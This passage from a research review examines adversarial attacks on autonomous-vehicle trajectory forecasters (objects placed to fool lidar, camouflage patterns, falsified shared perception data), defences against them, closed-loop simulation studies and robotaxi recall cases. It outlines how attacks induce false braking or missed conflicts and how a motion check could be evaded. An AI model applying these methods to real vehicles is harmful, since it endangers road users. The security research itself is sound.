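Yu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*, designed OMP-Attack to last longer and depend less on exact positions. It repeats the single-position attack for five consecutive forecasts to get five false states in sequence. It then uses particle swarm optimisation to search for one arrangement of objects that reproduces the whole sequence, scoring candidates on position, heading and the overall shape of the false path. The search treats each object as a single point so that the result depends less on the object's size and angle.

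They compared the two attacks on 50 nuScenes scenes with parked cars, using the same driving software as Lou and colleagues. Here a predicted collision means the parked car's forecast overlaps the ego vehicle's planned position at some moment.

| Measure | No attack | Lou and colleagues' attack | OMP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between forecast and plan (m) | 8.86 | 7.21 | 6.44 |
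| Average change in the ego vehicle's plan (m) | 0 | 1.19 | 2.39 |
| Scenes with a predicted collision | 0% | 42% | 64% |
| The same, averaged over four consecutive forecasts | – | 26% | 53% |
| The same, ego vehicle 1 m from the expected spot | – | 12% | 62% |
| The same, against AgentFormer | 0% | 28% | 26% |

OMP-Attack's clearest advantage is that it tolerates an ego vehicle that is not exactly where the attacker expected. When the vehicle was 0.4 metres or more from the expected spot, the earlier attack left the forecast over 14 metres from the planned path on average, further than with no attack. The objects still disturbed the forecast, but mostly in harmless directions. The earlier attack did better in the road runs, succeeding in 5 of 10 when the ego vehicle was 1 metre off its line, but those runs took place at walking pace and counted any large change of plan as a success.

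There is also good evidence that OMP-Attack's effect lasts longer, although the four forecasts, made half a second apart, span only 1.5 seconds. Contrary to the average, the earlier attack changed the ego vehicle's plan more than OMP-Attack did at the third forecast, by 3.76 metres against 2.98.

The evidence on object size is weaker. Yu and colleagues varied the object's diameter from 0.1 to 0.5 metres, and the share of predicted collisions ranged from 40% to 70% for OMP-Attack and from 42% to 60% for the earlier attack. OMP-Attack was therefore no steadier across sizes. With only 50 scenes, much of the variation could be due to chance.

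OMP-Attack also had no advantage in predicted collisions when the researchers computed the arrangement for Trajectron++ and applied it to AgentFormer. They suggest that filters may struggle to catch the attack because the resulting forecasts look smooth, but a filter would check the history. They did not test a filter or run the attack on a road.

### Cameras and shared detections

A vehicle without lidar can make the same kind of mistake. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited nuScenes camera images to simulate a printed pattern covering a car's body. The pattern looks different from each angle, so the car's detected position drifts as the ego vehicle moves past. On average, the detected box was off by 0.12, 0.29 and then 0.52 metres in three successive frames. The last increase, 0.23 metres, is about the size of the shift that put a constant-velocity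 forecast into the next lane.

Ju and colleagues ran the shifted detections through two complete driving pipelines, one using Trajectron++ for forecasting and the other HiVT. The planners braked at 3 m/s² or more in 55% and 62% of cases, which is stronger evidence of danger than a 1-metre change in the plan. The paper's headline success rate of 87.5% comes from 7 of 8 scenes, the same scenes used to design the pattern. The attack hardly transferred between detectors, since a pattern moved the box by 0.43 to 0.68 metres on the detector it was designed for but by at most 0.13 metres on another.

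*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) studies attacks on a different source of detections, the perception data that some vehicles share with one another. The attacker uses a stand-in forecaster to choose the path that would do the most harm, then falsifies the shared data so that a third vehicle seems to follow it. The attacker can also make an approaching vehicle appear to be out of the way, so that the ego vehicle fails to brake for it. This could be more dangerous than braking for a parked car.

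### Checking for impossible motion

A real car cannot turn round between two scans. Lou and colleagues used this to build a check that compares each change in heading with the largest change a car could make:

$$\Delta h_{\max}=\frac{v\,\Delta t\,\tan\theta_{\max}}{L}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $\Delta t$ the time between scans, $\theta_{\max}$ the largest steering angle and $L$ the distance between the axles. If at least two changes exceed the limit, the system replaces the suspicious states with predictions based on earlier states. The check flagged 178 of 400 attacked scenes and cut predicted collisions from 40% to 25%.

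The check may have missed the rest partly because its limit is loose. Lou and colleagues set $\theta_{\max}$ to 1 radian and $L$ to 2.5 metres, which allows a turning radius of 1.6 metres, while an ordinary car needs about 5 metres. The permitted turn also grows with speed, so if the speed is calculated from the false history, the attack can raise the limit. The limit for a parked car is zero, but a false jump of 1 metre in half a second gives a speed of 2 m/s, at which the check allows a 36-degree turn.

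Among the other defences, running the detector five times with random parts of the network switched off cut predicted collisions from 40% to 18% but slowed the system. Training the forecaster for ten more rounds on attacked histories reduced them only to 35%. PercepGuard, an existing tool that checks for inconsistent boxes, flagged 4 of the 400 scenes.

### Production vehicles and replication

Many production vehicles combine lidar with cameras and radar, but Lou and colleagues attacked only lidar. Cardboard that confuses the lidar may not affect a camera's view of the parked car. Radar measures speed directly, though only along the line of sight. If a car 12 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side moved sideways, radar would register only about a third of its speed. A system that weighed data from all three sensors might still reject the false motion, but a lidar-only test can't establish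 this.

Systems that combine camera and lidar are also vulnerable. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) describes objects shaped to fool both sensors at once. Its real-vehicle experiments covered only lidar because the team lost access to the car, so they tested the two sensors together at miniature scale.

The results also may not carry over to commercial trackers. The forecaster in Lou and colleagues' tests used five recent states, but a robotaxi may track a parked car for much longer as it approaches, and its tracker could treat a sudden jump after many seconds of stillness as an error. The test road also had no surrounding traffic to block the lidar's view or hit the ego vehicle from behind if it stopped.

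Yu and colleagues' rerun of the earlier attack comes closest to a replication, though one of its six authors works at the same university as Lou. Using the published default settings and 1,000 queries, they measured predicted collisions in 42% of scenes. Lou and colleagues had found about 40% with 100 queries and 63% with 2,000, so the rerun supports the effect but suggests it is smaller. The gap may be due to the different scenes.

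The rerun used only recorded data, and neither Yu and colleagues nor Ju and colleagues repeated the road test. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general problem with physical attacks on lidar, because few studies share their code or set-ups and different sensors make results hard to compare. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues published a common framework and confirmed with a 3D-printed object that an attack designed in simulation could work on a real lidar. Their objects hide cars from the detector, however, and a framework for attacks that shift a car's position would also need to standardize the tracker and the forecaster.

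## Simulations that connect forecasting errors to driving

In Lou and colleagues' road test, cardboard changed the path that the software planned, but the car never drove that path. A simulated vehicle can carry out a bad plan without hurting anyone. Simulations also show how often a bad forecast has no effect on driving, because a planner reacts only when another road user is forecast to be too close to where the ego vehicle will be at the same moment.

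### False alarms and missed conflicts

A forecast can be harmful in two ways. In a false alarm, the forecast crosses the ego vehicle's path but the other car never does, so the ego vehicle brakes or swerves unnecessarily. In a missed conflict, the forecast stays clear of the ego vehicle's path while the other car is on a collision course. ADE doesn't distinguish between these errors.

Forecasting errors of the same short duration can have very different consequences. An ego vehicle travelling at 50 km/h that can brake at 6 m/s² needs 16 metres to stop. A false alarm that makes it brake for 0.3 seconds slows it by 1.8 m/s, which it soon regains. But if a car pulls across its path 16 metres ahead and a wrong forecast delays braking by 0.3 seconds, the ego vehicle reaches the crossing point at 25 km/h instead of stopping. The same delay would do no harm if the other car were 60 metres away.

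False alarms are dangerous mainly because of the traffic behind. A following driver who has left enough room can stop too, so the harm depends on that driver's gap and reactions.

### An attack that hides a collision

Most attacks on forecasters try to raise the error or to fake a manoeuvre. In their 2025 paper on constraining the attacking car's future, Schumann and colleagues also designed an attack to cause a missed conflict, which they call a false-negative collision attack. In outline, it minimises

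$$J=\min_{t}\lVert \tilde y_t-e_t\rVert+\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_t-\hat y^{\,0}_t\rVert$$

Here $\tilde y_t$ is the attacking car's altered future position, $e_t$ is the ego vehicle's position, $\hat y_t$ is the forecast from the altered history and $\hat y^{\,0}_t$ is the forecast from the original one. The first term steers the attacking car into the ego vehicle, and the second keeps the forecast where it would have been without an attack.

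They tested the attack on the left turns from the driving simulator, again with Trajectron++ forecasting 1.2 seconds ahead. When the attack altered the car's path through its acceleration and curvature, 72% of the altered paths hit the ego vehicle, but only 1.8% of the forecasts showed a collision, compared with 1.5% without an attack. The forecasts' ADE relative to the recorded futures changed little, at 0.105 to 0.123 metres compared with 0.115 without an attack.

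The largest gap between an altered history and its original averaged only 5 to 7 centimetres. In effect, the attacking car approaches normally and then does something different once the ego vehicle has made its forecast. For this attack, Schumann and colleagues limited how sharply the car could accelerate and steer, but not how far its future path could stray from the recorded one. At 10 m/s, the permitted change in curvature moves a car 3.6 metres sideways in 1.2 seconds. No forecaster could predict such a swerve from a normal approach, so the result reflects the limits of forecasting more than a weakness in Trajectron++. A planner can allow for the swerve only by leaving room for what a nearby car could do, as well as for what it will probably do.

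The researchers did not run a planner, and the oncoming ego vehicle continued at its recorded speed. Each forecast was made at the last moment when the ego vehicle could still stop, so a planner that detected the swerve a few tenths of a second later would have had little chance of avoiding a crash, though it might have made the crash much less severe.

Zhang and colleagues describe a missed conflict that does depend on misleading the forecaster. In a recorded scene, a car moves into the ego vehicle's lane, and GRIP++ predicts the lane change early. Under a three-second attack with a 1-metre bound, the forecasts show the car going straight on, and the ego vehicle detects the lane change 2.5 seconds late. At 54 km/h it covers 37 metres in that time. The attack raised the average sideways error only from 0.61 to 1.22 metres, well below the researchers' half-lane threshold of 1.85 metres. A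 planner that uses the other car's current position as well as its forecast would probably detect the lane change sooner.

### Braking for a car that stays in its lane

Zhang and colleagues' main example is a false alarm. A car drives alongside the ego vehicle, and the attack alters its path by at most 0.5 metres over three seconds. GRIP++'s average error towards the ego vehicle's lane rises from 0.18 to 1.27 metres, and the first three forecasts cross the ego vehicle's path. The researchers then worked through the published planning code of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, and found that the planner would try to stop short of the crossing point, which would require decelerating at 12 m/s².

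That deceleration is more than tyres can usually deliver on dry tarmac, so a real car would brake as hard as it could and still overshoot. The figure is also calculated, and no vehicle, real or simulated, braked at that rate in the experiment. In a separate test, the researchers ran the complete Apollo 6.0 software in the LGSVL driving simulator. Apollo's forecaster, a recurrent network that uses two seconds of history, predicted a false lane change, and the simulated vehicle braked. The researchers do not report how hard it braked or how many attempts they made, so the test shows that the attack can work on a full driving system, but not how reliably.

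An attacking car directly ahead can also cause a false alarm. In another of their scenes, the car drives about 10 metres in front of the ego vehicle and varies its speed slightly. The average forecasting error towards the rear rises from 0.22 to 2.99 metres, and one forecast is only half its original length, as if the car were about to brake. The planner slows the ego vehicle to avoid hitting it.

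Gibson and colleagues connected Trajectron++ to a simple planner that chooses positions as close as possible to a goal. These positions had to stay on the road, at least 15 metres from the forecast positions of the car ahead, and within a set distance of one another. In one nuScenes scene, the ego vehicle was following another car at about 17.6 m/s (63 km/h). Altering the map image raised the average displacement error (ADE) for the car ahead from 1.97 to 26.52 metres and bunched its forecast positions together, and the planner chose a sudden stop. Setting the latest velocity in that car's history to zero had the same effect.

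This test shows that a bad forecast can produce a bad plan, but two features weaken it as evidence of danger on the road. The map change had a size of 20, where normal values run from 0 to 1, and was 800 times the change described as undetectable in the same study. The planner also has no braking limit, so it can plan an instant stop from 63 km/h. A car braking at 6 m/s² would need about 26 metres and three seconds to stop.

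### Collisions in 150 scenes

In AdvDO, Cao and colleagues counted crashes in a larger set of scenes, attacking the forecasts and simulating the ego vehicle with two planners. The rule-based planner follows the centre of its lane, so it never leaves the road but cannot dodge an oncoming car. The optimising planner samples many paths and picks the controls with the lowest objective value. The ego vehicle either followed a single six-second plan to the end or replanned every 0.5 seconds, in which case the attack had to mislead six forecasts in a row.

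| Outcome, out of 150 scenes | Rule-based planner | Optimising planner |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions, one plan for six seconds | 26 | 10 |
| Collisions, replanning every 0.5 s | 12 | 7 |
| Left the road, one plan for six seconds | – | 43 |
| Left the road, replanning every 0.5 s | – | 23 |

With replanning, the rule-based planner had roughly half as many collisions, and the optimising planner left the road roughly half as often. The drop from 10 collisions to 7 could easily be chance. The attack also changed between the two conditions, so the counts cannot separate the effect of replanning from the effect of the attack's harder task of fooling six forecasts.

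Cao and colleagues do not report how often the planners crashed without an attack, but the rate is probably not zero. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) gave two planners perfect forecasts in 50 recorded scenes chosen for close interactions, and one planner still caused a collision in 12% of them. The AdvDO scenes were different, so 12% is not the right baseline for them, but some of the 26 collisions may have happened even without the attack.

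The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle did. In one published example, a wrong forecast makes the ego vehicle stop and a car hits it from behind. A real driver would probably have braked, so replay exaggerates the number of rear-end crashes. It may also weaken the attacks, because the attacking car cannot respond when the ego vehicle slows down. *KG-ASG* (2026), a method for generating dangerous traffic scenes, addresses this by running the planner, recording where the ego vehicle went, and redesigning the other vehicles' movements up to five times. The paper warns against judging a planner that can brake, swerve or replan by open-loop attack rates. An open-loop test scores an output against a recording, while in a closed-loop test the vehicle acts and replans as the scene unfolds.

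### Why a brief attack fades and a sustained one is hard

If a false alarm makes the ego vehicle brake at a rate $a$ for a time $\tau$, it ends up $\tfrac12a\tau^2$ behind where it would have been, and the gap to a following car shrinks by the same distance if that car does not slow down. At 6 m/s², a false alarm that the next plan corrects after 0.5 seconds puts the vehicle 0.75 metres back. One that lasts three seconds puts it 27 metres back and slows it from 72 km/h to 7 km/h.

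Sustaining the error over successive forecasts is harder for the attacker. With the constant-velocity forecaster and positions sampled every 0.5 seconds, a 0.2-metre shift to the left looks like a drift of 0.4 m/s. The shifted position is then part of the history at the next forecast, so the car must move another 0.2 metres left to produce the same apparent drift. After five forecasts it has moved 1 metre, which is the limit set for the search attack, and a sixth shift would exceed that limit. If the attacker then steers back towards the middle of the lane, the forecaster predicts a drift to the right.

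A car that drifts sideways at speed $u$, within a limit of $b$ on its sideways movement, can mislead a constant-velocity forecaster for at most about $b/u$ seconds. For $b = 1$ m, that is 2.5 seconds at 0.4 m/s and 1.1 seconds at 0.9 m/s, a normal sideways speed for a lane change. A faster drift makes the fake lane change more convincing, but the car runs out of room in its lane sooner.

This limit does not apply exactly to a neural network, which can also make mistakes without a steady drift, but Zhang and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. On Apolloscape, the average sideways error fell from 2.49 metres when the attack targeted one forecast to 0.95 metres when it targeted all the forecasts in a three-second period. The average error along the road fell from 6.31 to 1.55 metres.

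Replanning gives much less protection against a missed conflict, because a correct forecast helps only if it arrives while the ego vehicle can still brake. Experiments without attacks also suggest that replanning more often isn't always safer. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) simulated an ego vehicle on nuScenes with a model trained only on recordings. Collisions fell as the interval between plans shortened to 2 seconds, then rose at shorter intervals. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) attributes a similar effect to errors that build up as the model repeatedly works from its own earlier output. Training the model in simulation cut collisions by 17% to 35% at the highest replanning rate, depending on the dataset, and made little difference when the vehicle planned only once.

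### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

Planning-aware metrics try to score forecasts by what they do to the ego vehicle without running a full simulation. Cao and colleagues used a set that Boris Ivanovic and Marco Pavone proposed in 2021. For each road user $i$, the method asks how much the cost $C$ of the ego vehicle's plan would change if the forecast $\hat y_i$ changed slightly, and gives errors for that road user more weight if the answer is "a lot". In outline,

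$$\text{weighted ADE}=\sum_i w_i\,\text{ADE}_i,\qquad w_i \text{ increases with } \left\lVert\frac{\partial C}{\partial \hat y_i}\right\rVert$$

Suppose the forecast for the car directly ahead is wrong by 1 metre and has a weight of 0.9, while the forecast for a distant car is wrong by 7 metres and has a weight of 0.1. The ordinary average error is 4 metres and the weighted average is 1.6 metres. If an attack raises the error for the car ahead to 3 metres, the ordinary average rises by a quarter, to 5 metres, but the weighted average more than doubles, to 3.4 metres.

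In the AdvDO experiments, the stronger attack raised weighted ADE by 40% to 53%, compared with 70% to 85% for ordinary ADE. Some of the added error therefore seems to have been in predictions that mattered less to the ego vehicle. This is not surprising, because the attack aimed for the largest error of any kind. An attack aimed at weighted error might well raise it more.

Metrics that weight forecasting errors by a derivative can understate the large errors an attack causes, because a derivative describes the effect of small changes. Suppose a car is a full lane away and the planner ignores anything beyond 2 metres. A slight change in the car's forecast has no effect on the plan, so its weight is close to zero. An attack that moves the forecast into the ego vehicle's lane then causes hard braking, but the error counts for little if its weight comes from the original forecast. Other metrics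 compare whole plans. The Planning KL Divergence, designed for object detectors, measures how far the plan based on the detected objects differs from the plan based on the true ones.

Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) object in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* that all such metrics still rely on recordings, in which the ego vehicle moves the same way no matter what the forecaster predicts.

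### Average error is a poor guide to driving

Tran and colleagues call the missing effect the dynamics gap. On the road, a forecast changes what the ego vehicle does, other drivers respond, and the forecaster then has to predict a different future. If cautious forecasts make the ego vehicle hang back, for example, other cars may cut in.

To measure the gap, they trained forecasters on data from SUMMIT, a simulator of dense city traffic in which other road users react. They then tested eight forecasters, from constant velocity to the neural networks LaneGCN and HiVT, in a simulated car for 50 scenes each. The car was driven by one of two planners: RVO, which looks a short time ahead and treats forecasts as certain, or DESPOT, which accounts for uncertainty and other drivers' reactions. The driving score averages speed, smoothness and safety, which is measured by how rarely the car came within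 a metre of anyone.

ADE measured on the recorded data had no useful relationship with this score. With DESPOT, forecasters with higher error tended to produce better driving. ADE measured during the simulated drives predicted the score much better. Tran and colleagues attribute 77.0% of the mismatch with RVO and 70.3% of the mismatch with DESPOT to the dynamics gap.

The percentages come from changes in a correlation coefficient. If a correlation of −1 counts as full agreement between low error and good driving, the reported figures imply correlations of about 0 for RVO and +0.65 for DESPOT on recorded data, and about −0.77 and −0.51 in simulation. The explanations overlap, so the percentages are not shares of a whole. Scoring several predicted paths instead of one also accounted for 0.70 of RVO's total of 1.00. With only eight forecasters, a single unusual model could shift these correlations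 considerably.

Computing time also affected the scores. When the planner had to keep up with the simulation in real time, the constant-velocity forecaster (1 millisecond) scored 0.753 and LaneGCN (24 milliseconds) scored 0.637. When the simulation ran 30 times slower, they scored 0.761 and 0.742. An attacker who could slow a forecaster down might therefore affect the driving without changing the forecaster's accuracy.

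Bouzidi and colleagues studied a similar question using larger, newer forecasters and real recorded scenes from nuPlan, a planning benchmark. One of their planners uses only the most probable forecast for each road user. The other prepares several plans for different forecasts and delays choosing between them. The driving score runs from 0 to 1, and a scene with an at-fault collision scores 0. The table gives minADE over six forecasts during the simulated drives.

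| Forecaster | minADE (m) | Score, single-forecast planner | Score, planner with several plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecasts | 0 | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.87 | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.94 | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini (86% fewer parameters) | 0.98 | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Autobot | 1.07 | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| Simple motion models | 2.93 / 1.52 | 0.697 | 0.748 |

The simple motion models have two error values because the single-forecast planner needs only a constant-velocity path, while the planner with several plans receives six paths. With the single-forecast planner, constant velocity matched the best neural networks even though its error was three times as large. Based on the published figures for all seven imperfect forecasters, including smaller versions of Wayformer and Autobot, the correlation between error and score is about +0.2 for this planner. For the planner with several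 plans, it is about −0.9, but it weakens to −0.7 without the simple motion models.

One possible reason is how steady the forecasts are. Bouzidi and colleagues measured how much the forecast for the same future moment changed from one step to the next, divided by the road user's speed. The result was 1.08 for constant velocity, 2.61 for MTR and 5.46 for Autobot. A planner that follows only the most probable path has to change its plan whenever another path becomes the most probable, and so drives jerkily. An attack could try to cause such changes while barely affecting the average error. But Tran and colleagues, who used different planners, found only a weak link between steadiness and driving, so the importance of steadiness probably depends on the planner.

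Some of the other differences are too small to interpret. In 50 scenes, the planner that keeps several plans collided once (2%) with MTR-Mini and four times (8%) with the full MTR. The simulated traffic also replayed recordings, so the tests leave out the reactions that Tran and colleagues consider most important.

Both studies compare forecasters on ordinary scenes, where most errors are moderate. Attacks can cause much larger errors, which may matter more. With the planner that keeps several plans, driving stayed about as good until the forecasting error in simulation exceeded roughly 1.3 metres, then got worse. The errors in the AdvDO attacks were 3 metres or more, though on different data and with a different measure. A large error under attack is therefore still a warning sign, but a small difference in error between two models is weak evidence of which would drive more safely.

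Open-loop tests, in which the vehicle does not act on its plan, can be misleading even when the traffic is adversarial. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) retrained two planners that go directly from sensor data to a path, one of which was DiffusionDrive. Retraining on adversarial scenes not designed for either planner gave DiffusionDrive its best collision rate on an open-loop adversarial test, but its collision rate in closed-loop simulation rose from 37.5% to 38.8% of runs. Retraining on scenes aimed at DiffusionDrive's own weaknesses cut the closed-loop rate to 19.2%, although this version did worse on the open-loop test than the three alternatives in the comparison.

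### Correcting predictions inside a driving model

Some driving models have no separate forecaster whose output researchers can replace. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for predictions inside three such models: one that imitates recorded drivers, one that learned by trial and error in simulation, and SMART, which predicts the movements of many vehicles together. For each model, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate a vehicle's future position from the network's internal values. The probes use a grid of squares 12.5 metres wide around the ego vehicle.

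In simulated collisions with no attacker, the first two models' internal signal for the other vehicle became clearly concentrated near the ego vehicle only in the last second before impact. At 50 km/h the ego vehicle covers 14 metres in a second but needs 16 metres to stop when braking at 6 m/s², so the models detected the conflict too late to avoid the crash.

The researchers then changed the internal predictions directly. If $g$ is the network's internal description of a neighbouring vehicle and $w^s$ is the direction that the probe associates with a chosen future position at time $s$, they replaced $g$ with

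$$g'=g+\frac{\alpha}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}w^s$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength and $S$ is the set of future times. They then used another probe to read the ego vehicle's planned path from a later layer.

In some scenes, the researchers replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one, which often brought the ego vehicle's plan back towards a safer path or the recorded one. In the rest, they inserted a false prediction that the neighbour would cross the ego vehicle's path, to see whether the plan would change to avoid it. Across both kinds of test, the plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation model, 37 of 58 for the model trained by trial and error, and 40 of 64 for SMART.

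Better internal predictions can therefore improve a plan, but the experiment also shows how a false alarm could spread through a model with no separate forecaster. The evidence for improvement is weaker than the totals suggest, since only 34 of the 181 cases involved correcting a wrong prediction. The squares are more than three lanes wide, so the probes would miss many ordinary lane changes. Jeon and colleagues also did not drive the corrected plans in the simulator, so it is unclear whether the corrections would have prevented any collisions.

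## Forecasting failures in robotaxis on public roads

Robotaxis have braked too late or unnecessarily because their software wrongly predicted what another road user would do. None of these failures was caused by an attack, but they are still useful evidence because commercial vehicles acted on wrong forecasts in real traffic. In the cardboard experiment, by contrast, the test car never drove the path its software planned.

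Most of the evidence comes from recall reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. A manufacturer files one after deciding that its product has a safety defect (NHTSA, *2025 annual recalls report*, 2026). Robotaxi companies own their vehicles and update the software themselves, so they have often already installed the corrected version when they file.

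### A right turn that never came

On 3 June 2022, a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, began an unprotected left turn across oncoming traffic. Another car was approaching at about 64 km/h in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the speed limit was 40 km/h. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the software predicted that this car would turn right into the Cruise car's path, so it braked hard to avoid a frontal crash. The oncoming car instead left the turning lane, went straight and hit the Cruise car's rear right side.

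Cruise argued that the prediction was reasonable because the car was in a right-turn lane, but the car's speed suggested otherwise. With the friction coefficient of 0.7 that Scene Attack assumes, a car at 64 km/h cannot turn in a radius smaller than about 46 metres, which is far wider than a typical city corner, so the driver would have had to brake sharply before turning. The forecasters in Scene Attack made the opposite mistake, relying too much on a car's motion and too little on the map. Cruise did not report how far away the car was or whether it had begun to slow.

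Cruise also maintained that stopping was the less dangerous of two options, and the police found the other driver most at fault. But the company determined that its updated software would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash.

This was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. With a single event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 22,000 turns to one in several million. The count also excludes wrong predictions that did not cause a crash.

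### The hidden front of a bus

On 23 March 2023, a San Francisco city bus with two sections connected by a flexible joint pulled out of a stop in front of another driverless Cruise car. The car detected both sections at first, but as the bus moved into the lane, its rear section blocked the view of the front. Then the bus slowed down. Cruise explained in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) that the software had predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving forward and the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late. It hit the bus at about 16 km/h and nobody was hurt, according to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*.

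Some such assumption is necessary. A driving system should keep tracking a cyclist who disappears behind a van, and the front of a bus normally shows where the rear will go. The system's mistake was to rely on a guess about the hidden front section over the visible motion of the rear section. Even a constant-velocity forecast based on the rear section, updated several times a second, would probably have detected the slowing sooner.

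Cruise had introduced the faulty feature ten weeks earlier. Its cars passed buses like this every day, and it reported that the crash depended on a rare combination of the vehicles' positions, the car's speed and when the bus slowed. In its simulations, such crashes were extremely unlikely even under very similar conditions.

### The same pickup truck, twice

The conditions that led to Waymo's failure lasted much longer. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along a shared turn lane, towing a pickup backwards at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo robotaxi came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup. Both impacts were at low relative speed and caused no injuries, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

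Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the wrong prediction to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. It does not describe the prediction model, but such an error could arise if a model assumed that vehicles move only in the direction they point, or directly backwards. For example, if a pickup were moving at 10 m/s and angled 20 degrees from its direction of travel, the model would predict sideways motion at 3.4 m/s, enough to clear a lane in about a second. The planner could then treat the lane as open while the pickup was still in it.

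The search in control-based attacks relies on the same assumption, so it excludes a vehicle on a tow hook. An evaluation that used only these attacks could not have found this failure.

The second collision also matters for security because two vehicles with the same software made the same mistake minutes apart, so the first was not a momentary fault. An error like this would be useful to an attacker because every vehicle in a fleet may repeat it for as long as the unusual situation lasts. The bus crash would be a poor model for an attack because it depended on exact timing.

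### Braking for traffic behind

Cruise's last recall concerned unnecessary braking. Cruise wrote in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) that its cars could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly approached from behind. It gave three possible reasons: a wrong forecast of the follower's path, less precise sensing at very short range, and a mistaken response to something ahead. Cruise did not say how much of the problem came from forecasting.

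NHTSA had been investigating since December 2022, after three rear-end collisions. Cruise counted eight collisions that may have been related to the fault. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the investigation, counts ten crashes to which Cruise vehicles contributed. Four of them injured a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist. The investigators also had data on 7,632 hard-braking events, about 760 for each of the ten crashes. They selected the events by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, without judging whether the braking was justified, so the ratio for false alarms alone could be quite different.

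On 28 April 2024, a motorcyclist riding between lanes in San Francisco came up quickly behind a test car from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, and crossed from its left side to its right. Zoox reported that the software wrongly anticipated a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle ran into the back of the car. Four days earlier in Las Vegas, another motorcyclist had hit a Zoox car that braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists four collisions to which Zoox vehicles contributed, all of which involved a vulnerable road user and three of which caused injuries.

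When a robotaxi brakes because it predicts a collision with someone behind it, the braking can cause that collision. One second of braking at 6 m/s² shortens the gap by 3 metres if the follower keeps a constant speed, and a motorcyclist weaving through traffic may be closer than that. The traffic behind in the AdvDO simulations could not react, but the robotaxi cases show that false alarms can cause rear-end crashes even when the people behind can react. They also show that those hurt may be riding two-wheeled vehicles.

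### A car creeping out of a driveway

In the clearest recent case, also involving Zoox, an empty robotaxi in Las Vegas collided on 8 April 2025 with a car that had been edging out of a driveway. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox attributed the collision to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the robotaxi's lane. The car stopped instead. The robotaxi had planned its path around the forecast and could not avoid the collision, although Claims Journal (2025) reported that it braked hard. This could happen, for example, if the planner aims for the space behind a car that it expects to keep moving.

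Zoox found that the fault occurred only above 40 mph (64 km/h). A corrected forecast is more likely to come too late at such speeds, because a car braking at 6 m/s² needs 27 metres to stop from 64 km/h but only 15 metres from 48 km/h.

The word "confident" matters too, because minADE ignores the probability attached to each path and could have missed this error.

Companies gave other causes for most of the robotaxi recalls examined from 2025 and 2026. For example:

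- Waymo vehicles that had stopped for a school bus set off again too early (Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025)).
- Waymo vehicles drove into motorway construction zones because the software gave priority to avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the zone (Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026)).
- Zoox vehicles could lose track of a person lying right beside them (Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025)).

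One of Waymo's two November 2026 recalls followed a collision in which a robotaxi obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo's software seems to have discarded information about the officer too soon, the opposite of the error in the bus crash, where Cruise's software relied for too long on an estimate of something it could no longer see.

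Avride's recall of August 2026 is harder to classify. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes 16 crashes. Some happened after Avride cars failed to slow for vehicles entering their lane, a failure that a forecaster should help to prevent. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), Avride blamed "scenario-dependent constraints" that led the system to make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres with high confidence. That description could fit a forecasting error, a planning error or both.

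### Ordinary motion that broke an assumption

The forecasting failures involved fairly ordinary driving. A driver went straight from a turning lane, a bus slowed, and a car edged forward and stopped. The software apparently assumed that each vehicle would move in a particular way and took too long to drop that assumption. Whether engineers wrote these assumptions or a network learned them is mostly unknown. The bus rule sounds hand-written because it explicitly linked the bus's two sections. The turning-lane rule could equally have been learned from data in which nearly every car in such a lane turns.

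The bus and the pickup were missed conflicts, and the braking for followers was at least partly due to false alarms. In the left turn and the driveway crash, which fit neither category well, the software predicted a conflict with the correct vehicle but in the wrong place, and its attempt to avoid that conflict contributed to a different collision. A test that only counts forecasts crossing the ego vehicle's path would record the left turn as a false alarm and miss the crash that followed.

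The recalls show that a commercial planner can fail to compensate for a wrong forecast, leading to a collision. They do not show that commercial forecasters are sensitive to the small changes used in attacks, because a pickup towed backwards departs much further from normal traffic than a position history shifted by 20 centimetres. The rarity of a situation in normal traffic also offers little protection against someone who can stage it.

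### What the filings leave out

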